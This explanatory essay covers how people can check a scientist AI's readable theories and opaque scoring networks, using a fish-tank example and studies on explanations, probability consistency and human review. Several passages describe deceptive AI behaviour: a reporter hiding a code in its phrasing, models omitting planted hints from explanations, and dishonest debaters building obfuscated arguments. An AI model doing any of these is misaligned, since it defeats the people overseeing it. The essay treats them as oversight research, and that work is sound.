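In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues against eliminating all leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If nobody has listed "scales", for example, a model with no leakage can't reliably recognise reptiles. He would accept leakage as long as the model predicts well when a person sets all the concepts to their true values. He adds that with an incomplete list, even a model with no leakage couldn't fully explain its predictions. This is a good case for leakage in a tool that people want mainly for its accuracy, but a weaker one for a scientist AI, whose reader needs to know that scales were the reason.

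The scientist AI's design should limit this kind of leakage. When the AI reasons through the statement "the tank is warm", it samples the statement as true or false and averages the resulting forecasts. With theory A and a lit tank, a 0.93 probability that the tank is warm gives a forecast of 84%, and 0.97 gives 88%. The forecast can't jump from "bloom" to "no bloom" between those two probabilities, as a concept bottleneck model's could.

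The Alignment Research Center notes that a reporter could also hide a lot of information in its phrasing without changing what its answers mean to people. For example, if the system wrote "the tank is warm" for tanks with snails and "the water is warm" for tanks without them, a later step could learn the code. Randomly rewording every statement before the next step would destroy the code.

### Words that nobody has yet

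If a list of concepts lacks "scales", someone can add the word, but sometimes no word exists for the missing concept. In 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that people won't be able to understand AI systems with existing vocabulary alone, because the systems' concepts differ from ours. They proposed inventing words that people and machines would both learn, for human concepts that machines need and machine concepts that people need.

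Neologism learning adds a new word to a language model and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, using examples of the behaviour the word should stand for. In demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of answers and another made answers more varied.

In a follow-up the same year, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain their new words in ordinary English. They tested an explanation by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations passed even though they contained words that seem unrelated to the concept to people but had a similar effect on the model. So a familiar word can mean something different to a model than to a person, and an explanation that works for the model can still mislead a person.

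The tank owner could introduce "tepid" for water between 22°C and 25°C. The system's theory would then become "warm or tepid tanks bloom if they are lit", which she would read correctly. Since she can define "tepid" with two numbers, she could also write "above 22°C" instead. A new word is more useful for a concept that is hard to define, such as the chess ideas that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's games. Such a word has no established use, so people have to learn it from examples and then show that they can apply it to new cases.

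### Predicting the system's other answers

Counterfactual simulatability measures how well an explanation of one answer lets someone predict the system's answers to other questions. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model says that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though both answers may be correct.

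*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced two scores. Generality measures how wide a range of other questions an explanation helps with, and precision measures how often the reader's predictions match the model's actual answers. The explanations of the language models it tested, including GPT-4, had low precision, and people's ratings of how plausible an explanation sounded didn't indicate how precise it was. Those models are long out of date, but the finding about plausibility is a good reason not to accept a theory just because it reads well. The 2025 paper extended the method to longer answers and found that explanations helped readers predict news summaries more than medical advice.

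A reader who knows the subject might predict well without any explanation. Two studies from 2026 control for this by having the same predictor answer twice. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the predictor first sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the model's new answer. It then predicts again with the explanation added, so any improvement comes from the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* uses the same two steps with people and language models as predictors.

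The result depends heavily on which questions are asked. Suppose the owner reads theory A and predicts the system's forecasts for 20 new lit tanks, four of them between 22°C and 25°C. She gets those four wrong and the other 16 right, for a precision of 80%. If none of the tanks had been in that range, she would have scored 100%, and the misunderstanding would have gone unnoticed.

### A test for one word

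Bengio and colleagues suggest testing their assumptions with paraphrases, translations, contradictions, entailments and minimal pairs (two statements that differ in just one respect). The owner could test "warm" with these and with borderline cases. She should write down the answers she expects before she sees the system's answers, so that the system's don't influence hers.

| Test | What she asks the system | What she expects |
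|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | How probable is "Tank 9 is warm"? And "The water in tank 9 is warm"? | the same probability |
| Translation | How probable is the same statement in French? | the same probability, if the words match |
| Contradiction | How probable is "Tank 9 is warm"? And "Tank 9 is cool"? | a total of no more than 100% |
| Entailment | If tank 9 is at 27°C, is it warm? | nearly 100% |
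| Reverse entailment | If tank 9 is warm, is it above 25°C? | nearly 100% |
| Minimal pair | If the thermometer is stuck at 26°C and the water is at 20°C, is tank 9 warm? Would its owner say that it is warm? | nearly 0%, then nearly 100% |
| Borderline case | If tank 9 is at 23°C, is it warm? | nearly 0% |

A system that sets the threshold for "warm" at 22°C would pass most of these tests. It could answer every paraphrase and translation consistently, never contradict itself, and correctly call a tank at 27°C warm. Only the reverse entailment and the borderline case would reveal that its threshold differs from the reader's. Consistency tests show that a system uses a word in one way, but the reader may use it in another.

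A system can fail a test without being at fault. The French word *chaude* covers both "warm" and "hot", so a good translation may correctly get a different probability from the original. Someone who speaks both languages should decide the expected answers in advance.

The minimal pair is a test for a human simulator, which would call the tank warm in both cases. The owner can include this pair only because she knows the thermometer is stuck. Where people can't find out the truth, as with the screen in the vault, nobody can write the expected answer. She could hide some facts she knows and test the system on those, but a system that passes might still fail where nobody knows the answer.

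Once she finds a disagreement, she can measure it. If the system's threshold is somewhere between 20°C and 30°C, asking about the midpoint halves the range, and seven such questions narrow it to less than a tenth of a degree. She should then check that the forecasts use the same threshold. To do this, she can ask about lit tanks at a series of temperatures and note where the chance of a bloom jumps from 10% to 90%. If the system's answers put the start of "warm" at 25°C but the forecast chance jumps at 22°C, either the word has a different meaning inside the theory or the forecasts don't come from the theory.

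The easiest fix is to replace "warm" with "above 22°C" in the text of the theory. She would need to repeat the tests whenever the developers retrain the system, because the meanings of its words could change.

A theory of realistic size might contain hundreds of words, too many to test this thoroughly. She could start with words whose meaning need only shift slightly to change a decision, such as "warm". She accepts a risk of up to 20%, and moving the threshold for "warm" by three degrees raises the forecast for a lit tank at 23°C from 10% to 90%.

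## Finding out what an opaque scoring model hides

Once the owner and the system agree on what "warm" means, she can read theory A correctly, but she still has to decide how much to believe it. Its posterior of 77% came from a prior and a likelihood, and she could check both by hand because she had eight tanks and a fixed 10% allowance for error. For most realistic theories, nobody can calculate the likelihood exactly, so a neural network has to estimate it, and she can't see how the network arrived at its number.

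### A readable theory with an unreadable score

A likelihood is hard to calculate when the theory and the data both leave things out. Suppose the owner's records are diary entries such as "tank 3 looks murky again". To calculate that entry's probability under theory A, she would have to consider every combination of unstated factors, such as the age of the water, the feeding, the pump and what she tends to call murky. In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues therefore expect to use the inference machine, the network that answers questions, to estimate likelihoods too. The standard alternative is to sample many combinations at random, which they consider too slow and often inaccurate.

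Now suppose the network favours theory B over theory A by a factor of four, and nobody knows why.

| Theory | Prior | Exact likelihood | Posterior | Network's likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/16 | 0.048 | 77% | 0.048 | 49% |
| B | 1/64 | 0.048 | 19% | 0.191 | 49% |
| C | 1/4 | 0.0006 | 4% | 0.0006 | 2% |

The factor of four cancels A's advantage from being 2 bits shorter. For a new warm, lit tank with snails, the forecast chance of a bloom falls from 75% to 51%. The wording of the theories hasn't changed, so the owner can't tell from reading them why the forecast fell.

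One lenient judgement would be enough to cause this. Tank 3 was warm and lit, had snails and bloomed, but theory B predicts no bloom. With our allowance for error, the bloom has a probability of 0.1 under theory B. If the network puts it at 0.4, B's likelihood becomes four times as large. The network may have learned from aquarium forums that snails often can't keep up with algae, or it may be responding to the wording of the theory. Checking that the probabilities of all possible results add up to 1, which exposed programs that inflated their own scores, wouldn't reveal the problem, because the network can give no bloom a probability of 0.6.

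Further training on data simulated from the theories might correct the mistake, because the data would include many tanks in which theory B holds and snails nearly always prevent a bloom. But most simulations would come from theories that already have a high posterior. If the network scores a theory too low, few simulations would come from that theory, and its low score could persist unless the developers make training return to such theories, which the method allows.

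### Scores from simulations and scores from language models

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, describe a system that scores some of its evidence in a way anyone can check and the rest with a language model. The system learns simple video games, which appear as grids of coloured squares, by playing them and by reading advice from an earlier player. Each theory is a program containing the rules of the game, such as "yellow kills the player". The posterior of a theory is proportional to

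(probability of the experience) × (probability of the advice) × prior

where both probabilities assume that the theory is true.

The system scores experience by running the theory. It sets up the game as it was before a move, repeats the move in 20 simulations and counts how often the observed event happens. If the event happens in 18 of them, its estimated probability is 0.9. Twenty simulations give a rough estimate, since an event with a true probability of 5% has a 36% chance of never appearing. But anyone who doubts the number can run the program 2,000 times and trace the result to a particular rule.

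The system needs another method for advice, because the rules of a game don't determine what a person will say about it. It gives the language model Llama 3.1 a description of the theory, asks it to advise a future player, and computes the probability that it would write exactly the message the system received. "Avoid yellow at all cost!" should be more probable under a theory in which yellow kills the player. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't an accurate model of how people talk, but point out that only the relative likelihoods of the theories matter.

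That takes care of errors that affect every theory equally, but the ratio between the probabilities under two theories can still be wrong. Suppose a neighbour tells the tank owner, "Get some snails." A language model might give that sentence a probability of four in a million if the neighbour believes theory B and one in a million if the neighbour believes theory A, a ratio of four. Perhaps the ratio should be 40, or perhaps 1.5 because people recommend snails for all sorts of reasons. There is no program we could run to find the right ratio.

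The advice helped overall. The median number of attempts the system needed fell from 2.5 to 1.25 when it read messages from human players, although 11% of those messages contained errors. In one game, a human player and a run of the system both received a false warning that green blocks were dangerous. Neither touched a green block in the first three episodes, while other players touched them five times on average. Trusting bad advice too much can therefore be hard to undo, because the learner avoids the experience that would show the advice is wrong.

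*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) relies entirely on a language model's score. The system learns a text game in which a player waters seeds to grow plants and feeds the plants to young animals. One language model writes a set of hypotheses in English, and another copy of the model uses them to predict the result of each action. The score is the total log-probability that this second copy gives to the actual results. The stated aim is to improve the model's predictions "instead of producing correct theories".

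The predictions did improve. The correct result of watering a seed was never among the model's top three predictions without hypotheses, but it was among them 94% of the time with hypotheses learned from the best selection of data. But some of the accepted hypotheses were false. One set included a rule that giving water to a cow or an elephant transforms it, although animals in this game grow by eating plants. Players can't water animals in the game, so the false rule never lowered the score. The same set mentioned bears and wolves, which aren't in the game. Another set was little more than a list of earlier moves and their results.

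Levy and colleagues then changed the game's wording but not its rules. For example, "You are standing on the water" became "The water is beneath you". Accuracy on watering seeds fell from 94% to zero. The hypotheses seem to have helped largely by showing the model how the game phrases its results. In a separate analysis of one such move, the hypotheses had raised the probability of every possible outcome, including the wrong ones, though the correct outcome stayed ahead. Levy and colleagues used a small language model and no penalty for length, and they suspect that both encouraged hypotheses of this kind. Still, the hypotheses were in plain English, and their high scores came largely from something other than what they claimed.

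### Do a model's probabilities agree with one another?

Even if nobody can see how a scorer works, we can check whether its answers are consistent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent language models this way with the Scientist AI in mind. In one question, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each source has been right before. It then has to give several probabilities, each in a separate chat. The correct ones are:

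- 25.8% that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful
- 11.4% that the plant will close, if the newspaper is careful
- 37.4% that the plant will close, if it is careless
- 30.7% that the plant will close

The law of total probability, which we used earlier to average over whether snails prevent algae, determines the last number from the others: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307. Separate chats make the test stricter, because within a single chat a model can adjust each answer to fit the ones before it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats consistency within a single chat as a weaker requirement.

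Potash compared each model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. The average gap in log-odds ranged from 0.08 to 0.37. The table converts these averages into factors so we can compare them with the factor of four.

| Model | Gap between direct and implied answers | Error of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.08 | 1.40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.13 | 1.46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.16 | 1.45 |
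| Grok 4.7 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.30 | 2.08 |
| GLM 5.3 | 1.30 | 1.51 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.45 | 1.65 |

The two most consistent models had average gaps of less than 2 percentage points, which is good enough for many purposes. But every model's error, shown in the last column, is larger than its gap, so answers can agree with one another and still be wrong. Part of that error comes from questions that describe reliability in words, where the model has to convert a word like "usually" into a number. A network that scores theories written in English would constantly have to make the same kind of conversion.

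Rewording a question and asking again helps with only some models. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but when Potash asked questions in three different wordings, most of GLM's inconsistency changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it, while much of Gemini's stayed the same across wordings. Longer reasoning made no clear difference for any model.

A large gap between the direct and implied answers is a useful warning, because direct answers with large gaps had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those with small ones, depending on the model. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But there was no general rule for which answer to trust. The implied answer was closer to the truth only 39% to 49% of the time, so breaking a question into smaller judgements didn't usually make these models more accurate.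 The Scientist AI design depends on that step improving accuracy, though its Predictor would be trained for the task, unlike these models.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models followed Bayes' rule more closely when they revised their probabilities. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that consistency with Bayes' rule declined over long interactions. It also found that, in the early rounds, beliefs decoded from a model's internal activity followed the rule much better than its stated beliefs did.

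### Training a model to reason like a Bayesian

Training can make a model's choices more Bayesian. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a small language model on a five-round task. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. One version had learned from the user's true choices. The other had learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong because the assistant has seen only a few choices.

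The version that learned from the Bayesian assistant agreed with it 84% of the time on new problems. The version that learned from the true choices agreed 69% of the time, and the original model did little better than chance. Teaching the model what the evidence supported therefore worked better than teaching it the right answers.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also decoded each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. Altering those beliefs changed the Bayesian version's recommendations only somewhat, and no single layer accounted for the effect. Putting the Bayesian version's beliefs into the other version transferred only part of the advantage. A network can therefore contain a belief, even a roughly correct one, that doesn't fully determine its behavior.

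Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between stated probabilities and decisions. Rewarding models for accurate probabilities improved the probabilities but didn't necessarily improve the decisions. When models were rewarded for good decisions instead, their decisions improved without a matching improvement in the probabilities, perhaps because the models had learned a shortcut. Likewise, the probability that a system prints beside theory B could be accurate even if the system didn't use it to make its forecast.

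### Explanations that leave out the reason

The owner could ask the network why it favours theory B, but its explanation might omit the real reason, as models' explanations often did in Young's tests with planted hints. In similar tests in 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. A model might also encode information in its explanation without readers noticing.

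These researchers could tell when an explanation left out the hint because they had planted it themselves. The owner has nothing to compare the network's explanation with, since nobody planted the factor of four.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the Scientist AI's explanations would feed into its answers, and that training would penalize any that don't support their conclusions. Training also adjusts the Predictor through the statements in an explanation, so those statements have to contribute to accurate predictions.

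This would rule out some unfaithful explanations, but it wouldn't reveal the factor of four. If the Predictor gives "Snails prevent algae from blooming" a probability of 0.49, the forecast for the new tank is

0.49 × 0.1 + 0.51 × 0.9 ≈ 0.51

The statement determines the forecast and the numbers are consistent, but the owner still doesn't know why the probability is 0.49 rather than 0.19. If she asked for reasons, the Explainer would propose more statements, and the same network would supply their probabilities too.

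In principle, a fully trained Predictor wouldn't make this mistake, because only the exact posterior minimizes its training objective. Before that point, whether training can penalize the mistake depends on how the theory is written. If theory B is a program that includes the 10% allowance for error, a probability of 0.4 for tank 3 contradicts the program, and training can penalize the contradiction. If theory B is only an English sentence, it specifies no probability for the network to contradict.

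Bengio and colleagues concede that the network may still have beliefs it can't express in words, so their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They worry most about a network that gives coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. Their safety guarantee covers only coordinated errors of that kind, not ordinary biases about topics unrelated to safety.

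### Checking the scorer

The most reliable check is to calculate the likelihood with a program instead of the network wherever possible. If the owner runs theories A and B on her notebook, both get a likelihood of 0.048. Comparing these results with the network's, tank by tank, shows that the whole difference comes from tank 3. She may never learn why the network gave that tank such a high likelihood, but she can replace its number with the right one.

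She can't do this for diary entries, or for a theory with too many unstated variables. She could test the network on small problems with known answers and hope that it does as well on the rest, but Potash's results are a reason for caution. All seven models were almost perfectly consistent on simple problems that stated every number, but Claude Haiku's average gap on the hardest verbal problems was a factor of 2.2. Running a program also doesn't explain any part of it that is itself a neural network, such as `looks_green`.

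The owner can also change the theory and see how the score changes. Deleting "snail-free" from theory B turns it into theory A, which fits the tanks equally well, so the likelihood should stay the same. If the network's estimate drops to a quarter, the unexplained bonus has something to do with snails. The owner can then reverse the condition to get "warm, lit tanks with snails bloom". This theory gets three tanks wrong, so its likelihood should be 81 times smaller than B's. If the network's estimate is also 81 times smaller, both versions get the bonus, and any mention of snails probably triggers it. If the estimate is 324 times smaller, only the claim that snails prevent algae gets the bonus.

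She can test the forecast in a similar way by telling the system to assume that snails don't prevent algae. The chance of a bloom in the new tank should rise from 51% to 90%. If it stays at 51%, the forecast doesn't depend on the statement about snails.

An unchanged forecast can mislead her, though. If the system has also considered "The snails in this tank eat algae", that statement may carry the same information, and deleting either one alone may not change the forecast. With 20 statements, she would have to test 190 pairs and then the groups of three.

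A forecast that changes when parts of a theory are deleted can also be misleading. WorldLLM would easily pass a deletion test, since removing its hypotheses cut accuracy on watering seeds from 94% to zero. Only the change of wording revealed how little of that accuracy depended on the rules of the game. It makes sense to test a theory by rewording it as well as deleting parts of it, using words that the owner has already checked mean the same to the system.

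She could also have a second network score the theories. If it gives A and B equal likelihoods, she knows at least one of the networks is wrong. This could catch a lot of errors, because models aren't all biased in the same direction. In Potash's tests, Claude Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its other answers implied, and Gemini's tended to be lower.

But different models can share a weakness. One of Potash's problems described batteries that a laboratory had charged either slowly or fast, and asked how many would keep their capacity if the laboratory charged them all at the same speed. DeepSeek and GLM each got one of the two speeds wrong. They gave the share that kept their capacity among the batteries actually charged at that speed, ignoring that the laboratory had mostly used slow charging on one production line and fast charging on the other. The two models made this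 mistake for different speeds, so comparing their answers would have exposed both errors, but they could as easily have made it for the same speed. Networks that learned from much the same text may also share its errors. If the internet exaggerates what snails can do, a second network's agreement is little better evidence than another website that copied the snail shop's claims.

When the scorers disagree and the owner can't tell which is right, she can work with a range. If B's likelihood might be anything from its exact value to four times that, the chance of a bloom in the new tank is between 51% and 75%. In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues suggest putting such intervals around the network's probabilities and using a stricter limit on risk when the interval is wide. The owner doesn't need a stricter limit here, because she accepts risks of up to 20% and the whole range is above that.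 She should turn down this tank whichever scorer is right.

She can also calculate how large a hidden bias would have to be to change her decision. The network would have to favour theory B by a factor of about 30 before the forecast fell below 20%. With eight tanks, that would take large errors, which she would have a good chance of finding. If A and B still fitted equally well after 1,000 records, a bias of about a third of a percent per record would be enough, as long as it always favoured B.

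## How well people can review a readable theory

Theory A could pass all these checks and still be wrong about the owner's next tank. For example, all eight tanks in her notebook hold fresh water, and the new one might hold salt water. Being able to read theory A protects her fish only if she notices that it may not apply to salt water.

Most experiments on readable rules measure something easier, which is whether people can apply a rule that is correct.

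### Learning from a machine's rule

In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie used the term "ultra-strong" for the best learning programs, which would teach people what the programs had learned and help them do better than they could by studying the same data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends this as a goal for automated science because it tests whether people can use a hypothesis, not just whether they like it.

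*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports the first experiment of this kind. The researchers disguised the relation "grandparent" as a rule about which invented chemicals give off heat, and showed examples to 22 students who knew Prolog. Thirteen tried to write down the rule, and one succeeded. The other 21 students correctly answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions about new cases. After reading the rule that an ILP program had learned, they averaged 5.24. Practice probably explains little of this improvement, because another 21 students who read the rule without first trying to find it averaged 4.33.

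A separate experiment with 78 students tested what makes a rule hard to read. Students did better if they could say what a rule meant. The recursive rule for "ancestor" was the hardest, and only 32 students recognised it. Those who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of seven, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. An invented predicate shortened the rule for "great-grandparent" from eight clauses to three, but this helped only slightly, and only in the most difficult version of the test.

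A correct rule can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. One group of 29 learned from examples, and another 29 also saw explanations based on rules that a program had learned. The explanations helped people with positions that could be won in two moves (p = 0.028), where the rule was to make a move that creates two threats and leaves the opponent with none. People did worse with the explanations when a win took three moves (p = 0.005), and the explanations made no clear difference when it took one.

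Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". A rule helps only if it is short enough to take in and applying it is easier than solving the problem without it. The three-move rule had seven clauses, but when people described their strategies, online participants rarely covered more than two and students rarely more than four. These limits are rough, because the main comparison included only the 58 people with middling initial scores, the student group was tiny, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect. Still, theory A fits easily within the window, and Batzoglou's formulas with nearly 200 parts do not.

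Teaching in stages may extend the window. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai and Langer, 2022) found that people understood concepts better when they learned them in order of increasing complexity.

Explanations written by language models have been less successful. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to find faults in electrical circuits by choosing the test that rules out about half of the possible faults. Among the 144 people they analysed, neither the language models' explanations nor short ones by experts made a significant difference overall. In an exploratory analysis, the experts' explanations gave people who had started well an improvement of about one standard deviation, but the language models' longer explanations did not help them. Yet AI judges had rated similar explanations by language models above the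 plain templates that had taught people successfully in earlier studies. A developer who used an AI judge to choose the clearest version of a theory could end up with one that teaches people less.

### Following a clear model into a mistake

Testing whether readers catch errors requires showing them a model that is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a formula. Some people saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Some saw a longer version with eight factors, but all versions gave the same predictions for nearly every apartment.

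People who saw the two-factor formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-factor model as a black box. Following the predictions would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The next apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it far too high. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The test statistics imply a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment (1,250 people) and 0.3 in the second (750 people).

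The third experiment, in which people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, found no such gap. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted earlier participants from the odd number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, they warned half of the 800 participants that the apartment was unusual. The gap reappeared among those who got no warning but was not significant among those who did.

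The flaw was visible in the formula, which adds $350,000 for a third bathroom even if the apartment has only one bedroom. The researchers had themselves used the formula to design an apartment that it would misprice. So the same readable model helped people who were looking for its errors but hindered people who were busy using it. It would help the fish-tank owner to look for tanks that theory A would get wrong before she needs a forecast.

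Explanations in ordinary language can also make people too trusting. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people judge whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and most also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o. The explanations did not change accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutrally worded explanation than when they saw none (p = 0.03), but the type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

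*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result. People accepted more of the correct advice when it came with explanations (74.6%, up from 69.9%), but they rejected about as much of the wrong advice (37.7% with explanations and 40.0% without). Experience with AI may matter. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some people made a first choice that differed from a wrong AI suggestion, then read a text explanation for the suggestion. Those with no AI experience switched to the suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those with some experience. The researchers did not test that difference statistically.

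*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides the best evidence on the other side, using logic questions from the American law school admission test. People corrected 27.5% of the AI's mistakes when they saw only its answers, and 47.5% when they also saw its explanations. The explanations also raised the share of correct answers they accepted from 62.5% to 89.2%. A likely reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to check the argument, whereas nothing on the screen shows whether a student really passed. The owner can likewise check in her notebook whether theory A gets seven tanks right, but she can't check a claim about what snails eat that way.

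Even in that study, people missed more than half of the mistakes. None of these experiments asked people to find a false statement in a long theory, which is closer to what reviewing a scientist AI would involve.

### The time it takes

Theory A takes a few seconds to read. A theory of a whole science might have 100,000 statements. At one minute each, reading them once would take about 1,670 hours, or 42 weeks of full-time work. Cyc's 30 million assertions would take 250 years.

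Reading each statement once would not show whether they are consistent with each other. About five billion pairs might conflict, and comparing them at one second per pair would take nearly 700 working years. Some conflicts appear only when three statements are considered together, and there are about 167 trillion groups of three. For example, "Every warm, lit tank blooms", "Tank 9 is warm and lit" and "Tank 9 has no algae" can't all be true, but any two of them can.

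The theory would also keep changing. If half of the statements changed every year, as XCON's rules did, reading the changed ones would take more than 800 hours a year. Three quarters of the pairs would include at least one changed statement, so someone would have to compare those pairs again.

A reviewer could read a random sample instead. If she reads 300 statements in five hours and they are all correct, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the statements are wrong. But in a theory of 100,000 statements, that still allows nearly 1,000 wrong ones. If the only wrong statement is the one that would kill the fish, her sample has a 0.3% chance of including it.

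### Reading only what matters

Reading only the statements behind a particular answer would be much quicker. Suppose the forecast for a new tank depends on 40 of them. The owner can read these in 40 minutes, and there are only 780 pairs to compare. Mistakes elsewhere in the theory can't affect this forecast, so she can ignore them. This works for occasional important decisions, but a system that gave 1,000 such answers a day would need more than 80 full-time reviewers.

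It also makes omissions harder to notice. If the system overlooks that the new tank holds salt water, the forecast could be wrong even if all 40 statements are true and consistent. The full theory might contain a statement about salt water that the system failed to use. The owner could ask which statements the system considered and left out, but that list would omit anything the system never considered. The apartment experiments suggest that she should also write down what she thinks matters before reading the explanation.

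Bengio and colleagues propose letting people ask for increasingly detailed explanations, which is another way to reduce how much they have to read. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) similarly describes letting someone ask for more detail about just one group of cases, such as women over 50. Suppose a short explanation has ten statements, and the system can expand each statement into ten more detailed ones, for five levels in all. The most detailed level has 100,000 statements, but someone who expands just one statement at each level above it reads only 50 in total.

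This saves a lot of time if the reader knows where to look. If the only mistake is in one of the 100,000 detailed statements and she chooses what to open at random, she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing it. A summary can look right when one of the details beneath it is wrong, so the first ten statements may not help her choose which to open.

Software can take over some of the reading. A proof checker tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the premises and earlier steps. Once a proof passes, a person needs to read only the premises, the definitions and the conclusion. They must still notice anything the premises leave out, such as the sticking switch in the heater example. Most scientific conclusions also depend on evidence that makes them probable without proving them.

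Programs can search for conflicts too. If the statements are in a simple enough logic, a computer checking a million pairs a second could compare all five billion in less than an hour and a half. For statements in English, a language model would have to judge each pair. Even if it raised a false alarm for only one pair in a million, someone would have to look at 5,000 of them.

AI assistants could also look for individual statements that seem wrong. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 statements are false, and an assistant flags 80% of the false ones and 1% of the true ones. A person would then check about 1,080 statements, which would take 18 hours instead of 1,670. The assistant would miss the other 20 false statements, probably the least obvious ones. The person might also accept some of the assistant's mistakes, as people often did in the experiments on AI advice.

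### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a more ambitious kind of assistance called debate. Two AIs argue for different answers in front of a human judge. One breaks its argument into steps, and the other chooses the step it thinks is wrong. The first then breaks that step into smaller ones, and so on until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to assess. With ten steps at each level, five rounds are enough to reach any of 100,000 detailed claims. The judge doesn't have to search the whole argument for a mistake, as long as the opponent can tell which part contains it.

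Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime chooses some number X and makes two claims:

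1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X, other than itself.

At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could always identify a false one could use that ability to find the factors. The honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument, so the judge hears the same complaint in both cases.

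Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more worried about the physics debates, where the dishonest arguments looked like honest ones. To build such a dishonest argument, a debater chooses a related claim that is probably true if the desired answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the claim supports the answer. After many repetitions, a debater defending a wrong answer will probably have several false claims to build on, without knowing which ones are false.

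Checking a few steps of a long dishonest argument doesn't help, because nearly all of its steps are correct. Honest arguments can be just as long. Two that the researchers partly wrote out already had more than 20 steps each, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. If a judge can be only 99% sure of each step, given that the earlier ones hold, a 100-step argument has about a 37% chance of being correct throughout.

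An expert can reach a conclusion quickly using concepts and intuitions that a layperson lacks, and an argument the layperson could check may have a completely different structure. Similarly, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an argument people can judge may be too long for an AI to write out, although the AI's own calculation is short.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make its conclusion wrong. If the owner had 80 tanks in the same proportions, the evidence for theory A over theory C would be of the second kind, because one wrong entry would hardly matter. By contrast, one bad step can ruin a proof with 100,000 steps. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

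*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. One AI, the prover, still breaks its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of having to identify the false one. The prover then has to choose a claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

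In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give each claim a probability of 50%. The prover can't show that either probability is wrong, because it doesn't know which claim is true. A prover therefore gains nothing from a flaw it can't locate. The underlying mathematical idea is computational indistinguishability, which here means that a prover with limited computing power can't tell the estimator's probabilities from the correct answers.

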